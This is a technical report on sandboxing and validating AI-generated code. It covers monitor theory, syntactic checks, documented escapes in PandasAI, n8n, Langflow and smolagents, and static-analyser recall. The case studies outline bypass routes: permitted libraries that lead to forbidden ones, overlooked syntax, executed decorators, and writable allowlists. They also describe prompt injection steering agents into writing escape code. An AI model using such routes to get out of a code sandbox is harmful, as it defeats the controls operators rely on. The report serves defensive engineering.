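Monitors that can do more than stop a program can enforce somewhat more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study monitors that can withhold a program's actions and release them later. Such a monitor can enforce the policy that any program that does something must eventually record an audit entry, by holding back the program's actions until the entry appears. If the entry never appears, nothing has taken effect, which the policy allows. This fails for actions that the monitor can't hold back, such as sending an email when the program needs the reply to continue.

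### Validators, monitors and rewriters compared

Schneider's analysis excluded mechanisms that change a program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues added these program rewriters, which are sanitisers for code, and compared them with monitors and static analysis. By static analysis they mean any check that accepts or rejects a program in finite time before it runs, so a validator counts. A rewriter *R* enforces a policy *P* if, for every program *M*,

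$$P(R(M)) \quad \text{and} \quad P(M) \Rightarrow M \approx R(M).$$

The output must always satisfy the policy, and a program that already satisfied it must keep equivalent behaviour. The sign ≈ stands for whichever notion of equivalence suits the application. Hamlen and colleagues place these policies in the resulting classes:

| Policy | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program terminates within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
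| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| The program halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

A monitor can enforce almost any policy that static analysis can, because it can run the same analysis when the program loads. A rewriter can too, by returning good programs unchanged and replacing bad ones with a program that prints an error. The one exception is the policy that no program satisfies. A validator enforces it by rejecting everything, but a rewriter has no acceptable program to return.

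The boot sector policy has the same form as the deletion policy, so static analysis can't enforce it exactly. A rewriter can do so by inserting a check before each step of the program, which in effect builds the monitor into the code.

A monitor cannot enforce the secret file policy because the policy compares what the program does with what it would have done if the file were absent. A rewriter can enforce it by changing every request for a directory listing so that the result omits the file. This prevents programs from reacting to the file without changing the behaviour of those that would have ignored it, so the rewriter doesn't have to determine which kind of program it was given.

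No rewriter can enforce the last policy, because we could use it to decide whether a program halts on at least one input, which no algorithm can do for every program. For any program *M*, we can build a program *M′* that takes a number *i* and an input *s* and halts exactly when *M* halts on *s* within *i* steps. The policy requires the rewritten *M′* to halt on some pair, so a systematic search will find one, say (*j*, *t*). If *M* halts on any input, *M′* already satisfied the policy, so the rewriter must have preserved its behaviour and *M* must halt on *t* within *j* steps. Running *M* on *t* for *j* steps would therefore show whether *M* halts on any input.

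Hamlen and colleagues also corrected the earlier account of monitors, which held that a monitor can enforce any policy whose violations can be found in finite time. A monitor may find a violation too late to prevent it. Suppose a program announces that it has finished with a resource, and a service then gives the resource to another program. The policy is that the announcement must be true. A monitor discovers a false announcement only when the first program uses the resource again, and by then both programs have it. They conclude that the policies monitors can enforce are those that both meet the earlier condition and can be enforced by a rewriter.

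The advantage of rewriters depends on what "equivalent" means. If only identical programs count as equivalent, a rewriter can enforce no more policies on individual runs than static analysis can. Under a looser definition based on behaviour, a sanitiser can do more than a validator, but only if it meets both conditions on *R*. A sanitiser that deletes every line containing a forbidden name generally meets neither. Its output can still do harm without using a forbidden name, and a good program that used one harmlessly may stop working.

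## What do parsing, blocklists and allowlists establish about generated code?

`validate_code` is one of several checks that inspect only a program's text. These checks are fast, always finish, and are accurate about the properties they test. But those properties are much narrower than harmlessness, and how much narrower depends on the check.

### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

The weakest check is whether the text parses. If `ast.parse` succeeds, the text follows the grammar of the Python version that ran the check. The program may still crash on its first line, for example because it uses an undefined variable. Some text that `ast.parse` accepts, such as a `return` outside a function, doesn't even compile. Parsing also can't show whether a program is harmful, since one that deletes every sale in the northern region parses as well as one that adds them up.

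Without a syntax check, an evaluation can give broken code a high score. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores code changes without running them. One change to the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943, and the model marked every criterion about runtime behaviour as satisfied. But Python couldn't import the changed file because it contained a stray fragment of a function signature. The system didn't include a syntax check, which could have caught the error.

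The next check searches the program's text for forbidden strings. If a search for "open" finds nothing, the text doesn't contain that string. The program could still call the function, because it can join two shorter strings to form the name and use the result to look the function up.

A check on the syntax tree can reject whole kinds of statement. If it rejects every `While` node, no accepted program contains a `while` loop, regardless of its layout, comments or strings. An accepted program can still run for an impractically long time, because a loop such as `for i in range(10**18)` produces a `For` node instead. *STELP* (2026), which describes a system for executing model-written programs under restrictions, has a narrower rule that blocks `while True`. On its own, that rule would accept a `while` loop with any other condition that never becomes false.

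`validate_code` has this kind of gap. It looks for `eval` only in `Name` nodes, but the syntax tree stores a name that follows a dot as an attribute instead. A program can therefore call the pandas library's own function `pandas.eval`, which evaluates an expression supplied as text, without breaking the rule against `eval`.

The strongest check accepts only listed imports and names. `validate_code` does this for imports but not for names. Suppose the developer extends it, so that a program may use only pandas, the variables it defines itself and a dozen harmless built-ins such as `len` and `sum`. A pass now proves that the program mentions nothing else by name. This is a real improvement, because the check rejects any built-in function the developer forgot about. It accepts the following program, though, as do the three weaker checks:

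```python
import pandas
table = pandas.read_csv("sales.csv")
table = table[table["region"] != "North"]
table.to_csv("sales.csv", index=False)
```

The program overwrites the company's sales file with a copy that lacks the northern region. This could happen without an attacker if a manager asked to see the figures without the north and a model saved the result under the old name.

The gap between what an allowlist checks and what the developer needs can be written down. For a program *p*, let *L* be the set of names it may use, and let *D* be the set of operations that the policy forbids. Let reach(*L*) be everything a program can get to from the names in *L* by reading attributes, looking up items and calling functions. The check establishes

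$$\text{names}(p) \subseteq L,$$

whereas the policy requires

$$\text{reach}(L) \cap D = \varnothing.$$

If programs may use attributes freely, the allowlist is sound only if the second condition holds. A machine can test the first condition instantly for each program, but the second depends on the libraries, so someone has to establish it again for every new version. The second condition is false if *L* includes pandas and *D* includes file writing.

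### Why the names in a program don't settle what it runs

Python and JavaScript make reach(*L*) large and hard to work out. Python looks up a name only when the line containing it runs. After the assignment `total = sum`, for example, later lines can call the built-in function as `total` without mentioning `sum`. A blocklist that included `sum` would catch that assignment, but it would not catch a function that the program obtained as an attribute of a permitted object. Similarly, a JavaScript program can select a property with a variable whose value is unknown until the code runs.

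A program can also use permitted objects to reach others. When one Python module imports another, it normally keeps the second as an attribute, so a program that may use the first can often reach the second. From any value, a program can reach the value's class and move from there towards the interpreter's internals, mostly through attributes whose names start and end with double underscores ("dunder" attributes). Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* warns that even `re`, a module for matching text patterns, can give access to `subprocess`, which launches other programs.

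Strings can also become code, through `eval` and `exec` in Python and the `Function` constructor in JavaScript. Less obviously, a string can name an attribute. Python's `getattr` takes the name as text, and Python's string formatting can read attributes named in a template. In the syntax tree, such a string is a constant, like the name of a column. RestrictedPython, which runs untrusted scripts in a subset of Python, had leaks through string formatting that were fixed in 2023, according to the change log in PyPI's *RestrictedPython*.

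### A permitted library that led to a forbidden one

PandasAI is a real library that does what the sales application does. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, examined an internal analytics tool built on it. The library sanitised the generated code before running it, but NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* reports that the team got around the restrictions by using acceptable listed names to call functions from untrusted libraries that the trusted libraries had imported.

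The attacker's prompt had to get past an instruction that limited the assistant's topics and then make the model return the attacker's code, which the application ran with its own access. Another demonstration exploited a separate class of error, in which a running program can change a check's rules because they are stored where it can reach them. There, the generated code added an entry to the list of attributes it was allowed to use.

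The vulnerability became CVE-2024-12366. NVIDIA's timeline shows how long the repairs took:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2023 | An outside researcher publicly reports the initial issue |
| 27 June 2024 | NVIDIA reports further issues to the maintainers |
| 16 July 2024 | The maintainers release mitigations for the reported demonstration |
| 22 October 2024 | NVIDIA brings in CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities |
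| 20 November 2024 | PandasAI confirms that it has mitigated the initial demonstration |
| 25 November 2024 | NVIDIA sends an updated demonstration of the remaining bypasses |
| 11 February 2025 | CERT/CC issues the CVE |

The July mitigations addressed NVIDIA's demonstration but left other routes to the same result open. This is likely when maintainers respond to each report by adding a blocklist entry, because each report reveals one path through reach(*L*) and leaves the others open. The maintainers later added a language-model check, which NVIDIA expects attackers to bypass too, and an extension that runs the code in a container, which NVIDIA considers the dependable remedy.

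### The same operation in a different syntax

n8n is an open-source platform for automating workflows, many of which now call language models. Users can put small JavaScript expressions into the fields of a workflow, and n8n evaluates them on its server. The expressions come from whoever edits the workflow and not necessarily from a model, but the server has the same problem as the sales application, because it runs code that it has no reason to trust.

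JFrog's *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* explains that n8n's expression engine passes the expression's text to JavaScript's `Function` constructor. Before that, the engine parses the expression into a syntax tree and neutralises potentially dangerous nodes, so it is a sanitiser in the strict sense. In *n8n Sandbox Escape*, Cohen (2026) describes one part that holds a blocklist of property names that could lead out of the restricted environment, and another that rewrites functions so that `this` refers to an empty object instead of the server's global objects.

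On 21 December 2025, researchers at Pillar Security found that both parts overlooked some syntax. The blocklist covered names after a dot and names in ordinary quotation marks, and the sanitiser inserted a run-time check wherever the name was in a variable. Neither caught names in backquotes, another way to write a string in JavaScript, because the parser gives them their own node type. The part that rewrote functions handled those written with the keyword `function` but missed arrow functions, a shorter notation. Together, the two gaps let anyone who could edit a workflow run commands on the server.

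n8n released a fix within two days that added backquoted strings to the check. A day later, the researchers had another way in. They supplied the forbidden property name as an argument to a built-in function that modifies properties. The sanitiser inspected property accesses but not the arguments of function calls, so it treated the name as ordinary text. Cohen attributes both vulnerabilities to incomplete analysis of the syntax tree.

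An allowlist of node types that left out backquoted strings and arrow functions would have blocked the first attack. It would also have blocked the second as the researchers wrote it, because that version still used arrow functions. But the step that got past n8n's fix was a function call with a string argument, which almost every useful program needs. Recognising that step as dangerous requires information about what each built-in function does with its arguments, which syntax alone doesn't provide.

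The sources disagree about which n8n version completed the fix. Cohen describes version 2.4.0 as the comprehensive fix, while OSV's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists 1.123.17 and 2.5.2 as the patched versions. An administrator would be safer relying on the versions OSV lists.

More escapes followed. The advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026) describes the December findings as additional exploits identified after an earlier vulnerability. Three weeks later, n8n announced the next one in nearly the same words, recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026). In July 2026, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026), users could bypass the sanitiser's handling of computed property names in what was still the default engine. Corgea's *n8n* lists switching to a newer expression engine as a short-term workaround for that flaw, but warns that the workarounds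 it lists don't fully remove the risk.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076* describes another flaw, which let an expression replace the sanitising function itself. n8n had stored the function as a writable property on an object that expressions could modify. PandasAI made the same kind of error with its editable list of permitted attributes.

The number of advisories depends partly on how much attention a sanitiser gets. n8n is popular, and a published escape draws other researchers to the same component, so the count is not a failure rate, and a less prominent sanitiser with no advisories could easily be worse. The sequence of advisories is better evidence of how well repairs work, because people still found new ways to express the forbidden operations even though n8n's developers responded quickly and knew exactly which component was at fault.

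### A validator that ran the code it was validating

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents, and its users can edit the Python behind its visual components. Its server had an endpoint for validating this code. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could connect to the server could use that endpoint to run their own code without logging in. Sunkavally (2025) explains in *Unsafe at Any Speed* how he discovered this vulnerability, CVE-2025-3248.

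The validator parsed the submitted text and picked out the import statements and function definitions. It tested each import by importing the module, and each function definition by compiling it and executing the definition with `exec`.

Python evaluates some parts of a function definition immediately, although it doesn't run the body until something calls the function. Given `def report(day=today()):`, it calls `today()` at once to get the default value. It also evaluates decorators, which are expressions above a function that usually wrap it in another function. An attacker could put an expression of their choice in either position, and the validator would run it when it executed the definition. Sunkavally found the route through decorators, and another researcher published one through default values after the CVE came out.

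The import test had a similar weakness, since importing a module runs the code in it. Sunkavally found no way to exploit this, because an attacker would first have had to place a file on the server.

Python can parse and compile text without running it, so a validator meant only to report syntax errors could have stopped there. Langflow's validator also executed the code, so even a correct verdict came too late to prevent damage. The blocklists in PandasAI and n8n, by contrast, failed because they accepted code they should have rejected.

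Langflow's patch required a login to reach the address but didn't change the validation method. Sunkavally points out that logged-in users can still run code on the server, by design. Consistent with this, GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) classifies the flaw as missing authentication, not code injection. It also reports that attackers are exploiting the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. A login wouldn't protect the sales application if it validated code this way, because its untrusted code comes from its own model.

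### What the maintainers of restricted Pythons promise

Some projects do far more to restrict Python than `validate_code`, which checks for a list of names. RestrictedPython replaces Python's `compile` function with one that allows only approved syntax. According to its documentation, this isn't enough, because a compiled program can still call every library. It therefore also supplies a reduced set of built-in functions, and developers can route every attribute access through a function that applies their policy. These measures are meant to shrink reach(*L*) as well as check names.

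The maintainers nevertheless describe the tool as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". It helps a developer define a trusted environment and run untrusted code inside it, so the result is only as safe as that environment.

The change log shows how much work an allowlist takes, even for people who understand it well. Each new version of Python brings new syntax, and the maintainers must decide whether to allow it. RestrictedPython 6.0, released in November 2022, allowed the `except*` syntax, which handles several errors at once. Version 8.0 removed it in January 2025 because it might let code escape the restrictions (CVE-2025-22153). The maintainers allowed the `...` statement in 2019, withdrew it four months later because they had not checked its security implications, and allowed it again in May 2026.

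RestrictedPython 8.3 fixed another escape in June 2026. The package forbids parameter names that start with an underscore, because such a name could replace one of its protective functions. The rule didn't cover parameters that a caller can supply only by position, which Python marks with a slash in the function definition. As in n8n, the rule was right, but the developers applied it to too few forms of syntax. A preliminary release a few weeks earlier had allowed the package to run on Python 3.15, with a warning that nobody had yet done a security audit.

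Python once included a library for "restricted execution", which it has since dropped. An old page of Python's documentation explains that the developers preferred this term to "safe-Python" because "true safety is hard to define". The same page nevertheless claims that untrusted code could not break out of its "padded cell".

The local executor in Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing Python, is a custom interpreter. It works through the syntax tree one operation at a time, blocks imports that the developer hasn't authorised, limits the total number of operations and raises an error for any operation it doesn't define. It allowlists behaviour as well as text, and in principle is much stronger than `validate_code`.

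Hugging Face now describes its local Python interpreter more cautiously. In early 2025, the company called the interpreter safer than the normal one but "certainly not watertight". Another version of the guide said that no solution would be completely safe. *Python code executors*, for version 1.26.0, says the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and refers anyone with untrusted code to a remote executor.

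Several advisories support the stronger wording. The advisory for CVE-2025-5120 in GitLab's database describes how attackers could use approved modules and functions to execute arbitrary code, the same error as in PandasAI. The maintainers fixed this in version 1.17.0. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025) then reported that the executor's check on dunder attributes was incomplete in versions before 1.21.0 and allowed an escape. An attacker would need a prompt injection to make the agent write the necessary code. In March 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) recorded that the fix was also incomplete. It names the functions that evaluate function calls, `with` statements and combined assignments such as `x += 1`. The two main scores in that record are low and medium, so this flaw isn't comparable to the Langflow one, but it is another case of a rule that holds for most syntax and not all of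 it.

Developers can also weaken the protection themselves, because smolagents lets them authorise more imports. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* advises against this. It recommends limiting the generated Python to logic, arithmetic, text handling and tool calls, and writing a specific, constrained tool for anything that touches a database or the internet. An authorised import can cause harm even if the program never bypasses the restrictions. Hugging Face gives the example of the image library Pillow, which a program could use, once authorised, to save thousands of images and fill the disk.

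### Research systems still use these gates

Many research systems from 2026 that run model-written code still check it first using a syntax tree and blocklists or allowlists. *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, an agent that answers questions about the positions and movements of objects in images and video. A model writes one short block of Python at a time and sees the result before writing the next. Before each block runs, a checker parses it and rejects file operations, network access, `exec`, `eval` and direct imports of certain GPU libraries.

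SpatialClaw then searches the text with regular expressions (patterns that match text) for calls the tree check may miss, such as `.save` and `.to_csv`. This second pass would have rejected the program that overwrote the sales file. Like any blocklist, it needs a pattern for each of the other pandas methods that write files. SpatialClaw also keeps variables from one block to the next, so the text of a block doesn't show what its variables contain. A checker that reads only that block has even less information than `validate_code`, which receives the whole program.

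*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) uses a similar gate, called AST-Guard, in a system where a coding agent repeatedly rewrites the Python that surrounds a language model. The gate bans a long list of imports, calls and attributes, which the developers adjust to the task. For mathematical tasks, they permit `eval` and `compile` so that programs can evaluate formulas, but keep the other bans. Permitting `eval` weakens those bans, because a banned call inside the string given to `eval` doesn't appear as a call in the syntax tree. The system also runs everything in a sandbox with time limits and an empty environment, which presumably made the exception acceptable.

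*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent for questions about medicines that is stricter about imports. Its programs may import only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`, and the check rejects any program that contains a banned type of node. Its designers recognise that a program that follows these rules could still try to reach the host process through Python's objects, so they let it interact with the host only through a proxy.

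Some of these papers claim only what a syntactic gate can support. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), models write programs that set the internal values of small neural networks. The system enforces an import allowlist in the syntax tree and again when the program runs. The paper's threat model is "a non-adversarial writer" that might read data or embed tables by accident. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026), which describes a controller for coding agents, claims only that the workflow is "command-bounded and validation-gated" and disclaims any formal guarantee of safety. A developer who copies such a gate into a product that reads customers' comments changes the threat model, because a comment could be written to manipulate the model.

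### Accidents, and errors a model can use

Syntactic checks work well against accidents. A model that produces a forbidden operation by mistake usually writes it in the ordinary way, not in a form that evades the check. For example, it usually opens a file with `open`, which a blocklist containing that name will catch. These checks also take very little compute.

These checks also rarely disrupt ordinary work, at least when they are fitted to the task. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, the validation step rejected fewer than 1% of the generated programs, and in those cases the agent looked up the information directly instead. The rejection rate doesn't measure protection, because a check that missed every dangerous program could have the same rate.

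Many useful checks catch ordinary programming errors rather than security violations. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies 29 checks to model-written programs that control a physical process, and only six of them cover security and sandboxing. The others detect faults such as unguarded divisions, outputs outside the permitted range and paths through the program that return nothing. The security checks also catch accidental violations. For example, models sometimes stored values on a function to keep them between calls, which is forbidden.

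A static check can find mistakes that a trial run hides. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes a checker for scripts that use chip-design software. The software's Python interface exposes every function name, whether or not the function behind it exists, so a model can invent a function and get no error when it tests its script. The checker compares the calls in the syntax tree with rules drawn from the documentation. It also looks for wrong arguments, values of the wrong type and errors that the script silently ignores. It raised no false alarms on the 158 reference solutions, although its designers caution that this doesn't guarantee the same result on other scripts.

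The checker returns its findings to the model, which can repair the script before submitting it. When SpatialClaw rejects code, it also sends the model a message identifying the forbidden module, function or pattern, and the model tries the step again. In an example from *STELP*, the system blocked a program that called a forbidden dunder method and turned the error into written feedback. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote the program without the call, keeping the original logic. A bare `False` from `validate_code` doesn't show the model what to fix, so returning the name of the rule and the line that broke it would be an easy improvement for the sales application.

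The same message also helps an attacker, because it shows which rule the program broke. A model following injected instructions can then try another form of the same operation, much as the researchers did with n8n. The developer can limit the number of attempts and log repeated rejections for someone to review. A model without injected instructions will normally stop trying to open files once it is told "file access is not allowed", so a series of programs that try to open the same file in different ways is worth investigating, even if the last one passes.

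## How much unsafe code do static analysers miss?

A developer who has lost confidence in `validate_code` could replace it with an existing static analyser and run a generated program only if the analyser reports nothing. These tools have hundreds of rules written by security engineers, so they should catch more than a check for three names does. Researchers have found that two popular analysers flag anywhere from 4% to 94% of insecure model-written Python programs. Much of this range comes from the choice of test programs.

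### How Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL differ

Bandit checks only Python. Like `validate_code`, it builds a syntax tree and runs checks on it. Semgrep covers many languages, and its rules are patterns that resemble the code they match. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), CodeQL first turns the source code into a database that includes graphs of how data flows through the program, and each check is a query on that database. A query can therefore track tainted data from one function to another, which a rule that matches a single line can't do.

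This depth makes CodeQL slower and, in some languages, means it needs code that compiles. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) ran three analysers on C and C++ code from ten models. CodeQL could analyse only the files that compiled, and some didn't because of syntax errors or unsupported libraries. A gate that treats "no findings" as a pass would need to check that CodeQL had analysed the file.

### From 4% to 94%

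*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, by Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, reports the widest range of results. They had two Qwen2.5 models (14 and 72 billion parameters) and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash write Python programs for three benchmarks, then ran Semgrep and Bandit on the programs. They didn't test CodeQL because part of the study runs an analyser after every line of code, and CodeQL is too slow for that.

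The team measured security independently of the analysers, using each benchmark's security tests, working exploits or model judge. They included only programs that worked, and counted a program as flagged if either analyser raised an alert.

| Benchmark | Model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5 14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
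| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5 72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5 14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5 72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5 14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5 72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% |
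| RiskyPy | DeepSeek | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

The analysers flagged only 4.2–5.6% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus, a benchmark of 140 tasks based on the 25 most dangerous weaknesses in the CWE catalogue. Many of these weaknesses leave no pattern in the code for a rule to match. For example, a program that lets any user read any other user's orders is missing a permission check, but no particular line in it is wrong.

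On BaxBench, whose tasks are server applications, recall was 32.4% for DeepSeek's programs. It was 87.5% for the smaller Qwen model, but that figure comes from 12 working programs, too few to support a conclusion.

The recall of 80.0–93.8% on RiskyPy partly reflects how the benchmark's developers selected its tasks. They kept a task only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution. The solutions therefore tend to trigger these two tools, and the recall figures are weak evidence of how many insecure programs the tools would flag on tasks chosen another way.

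The high recall is also less impressive because a validator can reach 100% recall by rejecting everything, and the analysers flagged between 75.5% and 89.6% of all working RiskyPy programs, whether secure or not (the "flagged" column).

### What rejecting flagged programs achieves

Suppose a developer uses the two analysers as a gate for DeepSeek's SecEvalPlus programs. Of the 347 working programs, about 215 are insecure. The analysers flag 12, of which 9 are insecure. After the gate rejects those 12, the insecure share of what remains is

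$$\frac{215 - 9}{347 - 12} = \frac{206}{335} \approx 61.5\%.$$

Without the gate it was 62.0%. Someone who runs an accepted program is hardly safer than someone who never installed an analyser.

The same calculation for DeepSeek's other programs gives quite different results. The percentages in the study imply these counts:

| Benchmark | Insecure before the gate | Insecure programs rejected | Secure programs rejected | Insecure after the gate |
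|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 215 of 347 (62.0%) | 9 of 215 | 3 of 132 | 206 of 335 (61.5%) |
| BaxBench | 68 of 166 (41.0%) | 22 of 68 | 35 of 98 | 46 of 109 (42.2%) |
| RiskyPy | 96 of 211 (45.5%) | 90 of 96 | 99 of 115 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) |

On BaxBench, the gate slightly raises the insecure share among accepted programs, because it rejects 35.7% of the secure programs but only 32.4% of the insecure ones. On RiskyPy, it lowers the insecure share to 27.3%, but it also rejects 99 of the 115 secure programs. The counts combine three runs of the same tasks, so a difference as small as the one on BaxBench could be due to chance.

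One Semgrep rule contributes heavily to the BaxBench result. It flags the setting that lets an application accept network connections from outside its container, which every application in the benchmark needs so that the tests can reach it. A developer who knew this could turn the rule off. Lunghi and colleagues used a standard set of 225 Semgrep rules without adjusting it, so their figures describe an analyser as most people would first install it.

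*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) compares vulnerable code with fixed versions of the same code. In C and C++, Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones. A single rule, against an unsafe use of the function `memset`, produced 63% of all findings and fired in 3,837 vulnerable cases and 3,932 fixed ones. This is a hard test because a fix may change only a few lines and leave the code that triggers other alerts unchanged. Semgrep still had the study's highest F1 score, so a ranking by F1 would have hidden how often it flagged fixed code.

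Semgrep may also report many issues while missing the important vulnerabilities. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free edition reported 19 issues in four WordPress plugins with known vulnerabilities, but none matched a known vulnerability. Four plugins are a tiny sample, and according to the paper, better rules might have found more.

### Fewer alerts, but few more secure programs

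A model can also use an analyser's report to repair its program. Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of doing this. In the first, called Steering, Semgrep checks the code after each new line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue. A second method puts the alert in a code comment instead. In the other two, the model rewrites the whole program until Bandit or Semgrep reports nothing, for up to five rounds.

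Applying all four methods to all three models on RiskyPy gives 12 comparisons with unguided generation. The share of programs that worked and triggered no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by between 12.3 and 48.4 percentage points. But according to the benchmark's own judge, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only 2 of the 12, both with DeepSeek. Rewriting with Bandit gained 13.7 points and Steering gained 11.9. DeepSeek gained nearly as much, 11.0 points, when it criticised and revised its own code without an analyser.

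A developer who measured progress by counting alerts would therefore have greatly overestimated the improvement. On RiskyPy, 8.6–12.1% of the alerts that interrupted Steering disappeared from a program that still worked and was still insecure. Some of these programs may have had a second, unrelated weakness, so the model had not necessarily disguised the one that triggered the alert.

The success of repairs also depends on the model. When the alert concerned `eval`, Steering turned an insecure program into a working, secure one in 21 of 33 cases with DeepSeek and broke none. With the larger Qwen model, it succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23 programs. Removing `eval` usually means restructuring the surrounding code, and the Qwen models often deleted the call without replacing what it did. They did better on alerts that needed only a substitution, such as a safer XML parser.

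Models also followed alerts that were wrong for the task. On BaxBench, they removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to ignore recommendations that conflicted with the task. The share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that the exploits could attack also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but this isn't good evidence of better security, because an exploit can't reach a server that has stopped accepting connections.

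Broken code can make CodeQL's results look better too. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) re-examined methods meant to make models write secure code. For one of them, Sven, CodeQL rated 66.3% of the output secure, but only 7.0% both worked and passed every analyser and test. For another, PromSec, the figures were 98.5% and 15.5%. These gaps are a reason to check that programs work before comparing models by their scan results, but they don't measure CodeQL's recall, because they include code that didn't run.

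### What remains in code that passes

*Beyond Static Guarantees* describes a pipeline that tries to exploit code that static analysers don't flag. Bandit and Semgrep reported nothing on 654 of its 1,355 Python programs. A language model flagged possible weaknesses in 235 of those and confirmed them with working exploits in 83, or 12.7% of the 654.

The true share could be higher, since nobody tried to exploit the other 419 programs. It would probably be lower for ordinary code, because the programs came from collections of risky and deliberately vulnerable code. One such collection, RedCode, supplied 88% of the confirmed weaknesses. The same model also proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, so it could make the same mistake in both steps. It confirmed every suspected case of predictable random numbers, perhaps because the test only had to show that the program used an ordinary random number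 generator.

The most common confirmed weakness, with 27 cases, was code that an attacker could force to use excessive memory or time. None of the suspected code injection flaws was confirmed. Some of the other misses occurred because the analysers lacked a rule. For example, Bandit and Semgrep reported no weak password hashing in any of the 1,355 programs, but the exploits confirmed nine cases in programs that had passed. Once someone notices such a gap, a developer can fix it by adding a rule.

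The scanners took 77 seconds for the whole collection, and the model stages took almost 29 hours, so it makes sense to run static analysis first, even if it misses a lot of unsafe code.

All these studies measure weaknesses that someone could exploit, not how often generated programs do harm when they first run.

### Code that is meant to do harm

The best evidence on code that does harm when it runs comes from studies of malicious packages, which attackers upload to the public JavaScript and Python libraries, npm and PyPI, for developers to install. People wrote most of these packages to attack other victims, so they are only a proxy for model-written code. But a typical package collects data from the machine and sends it to the attacker, and a model might write code that does the same if it followed an instruction hidden in a customer's comment.

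Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. Six of the results show how widely the tools differ:

| Tool | How it works | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags calls to sensitive functions | 50.4% | 98.7% |
| OSSGadget | Matches text patterns | 50.4% | 91.6% |
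| GuardDog | Semgrep rules and package metadata | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| GENIE | CodeQL queries | 99.8% | 46.1% |
| SocketAI | A language model reads the code | 98.2% | 44.4% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 98.2% | 93.8% |

Guo and colleagues explain the differences by distinguishing capability from intent. Harmless and malicious packages call the same functions. A package that starts another program might be compiling itself or giving an attacker control of the machine. Packj flags the capability, so it finds nearly all malicious packages but also raises thousands of false alarms. GENIE looks for strong evidence of intent. One of its queries requires several kinds of system information to flow to the same web address, so it misses a package that steals only one kind. Checking the sales application involves the same difficulty, because a program that sends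 customer records to an outside address could be stealing them or running an export the manager requested.

GuardDog does well overall, with over 94% recall on data theft and on running system commands. Its recall is 7% for packages that generate code at runtime and then execute it, which its rules weren't designed to detect. Few packages in the collection do this, so the gap hardly affects the average, but an attacker who knew about it could use that method every time.

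The researchers found no evasion technique in 80.3% of the malicious packages, which they attribute to npm not requiring a scan before publication. Attackers who knew they had to pass a scan would be more likely to try to evade it. The benchmark may favour GuardDog and OSSGadget, because the experts who labelled the packages looked at the places those two tools had flagged.

Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, because almost half the packages in the test were malicious. GuardDog wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the harmless ones. If one package in 1,000 were malicious, GuardDog would flag about 90 malicious packages and 2,450 harmless ones out of every 100,000, a precision of around 3.5%. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since the harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which cause more false alarms than average.

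About one malicious package in 1,000 is a realistic rate for PyPI. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found roughly that proportion among 91,949 packages, an average of 2.48 a day over 37 days. Its developers had set it to flag only 0.1% of harmless packages, and it raised two false alarms a day. *MalGuard* (2025) reports another field test, in which a detector flagged 144 of 64,348 new packages and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the false alarms in that test were demonstrations that called suspicious functions without doing any harm. Neither trial measured recall, the share of malicious packages that a detector catches, because nobody reviewed the tens of thousands of packages that passed.

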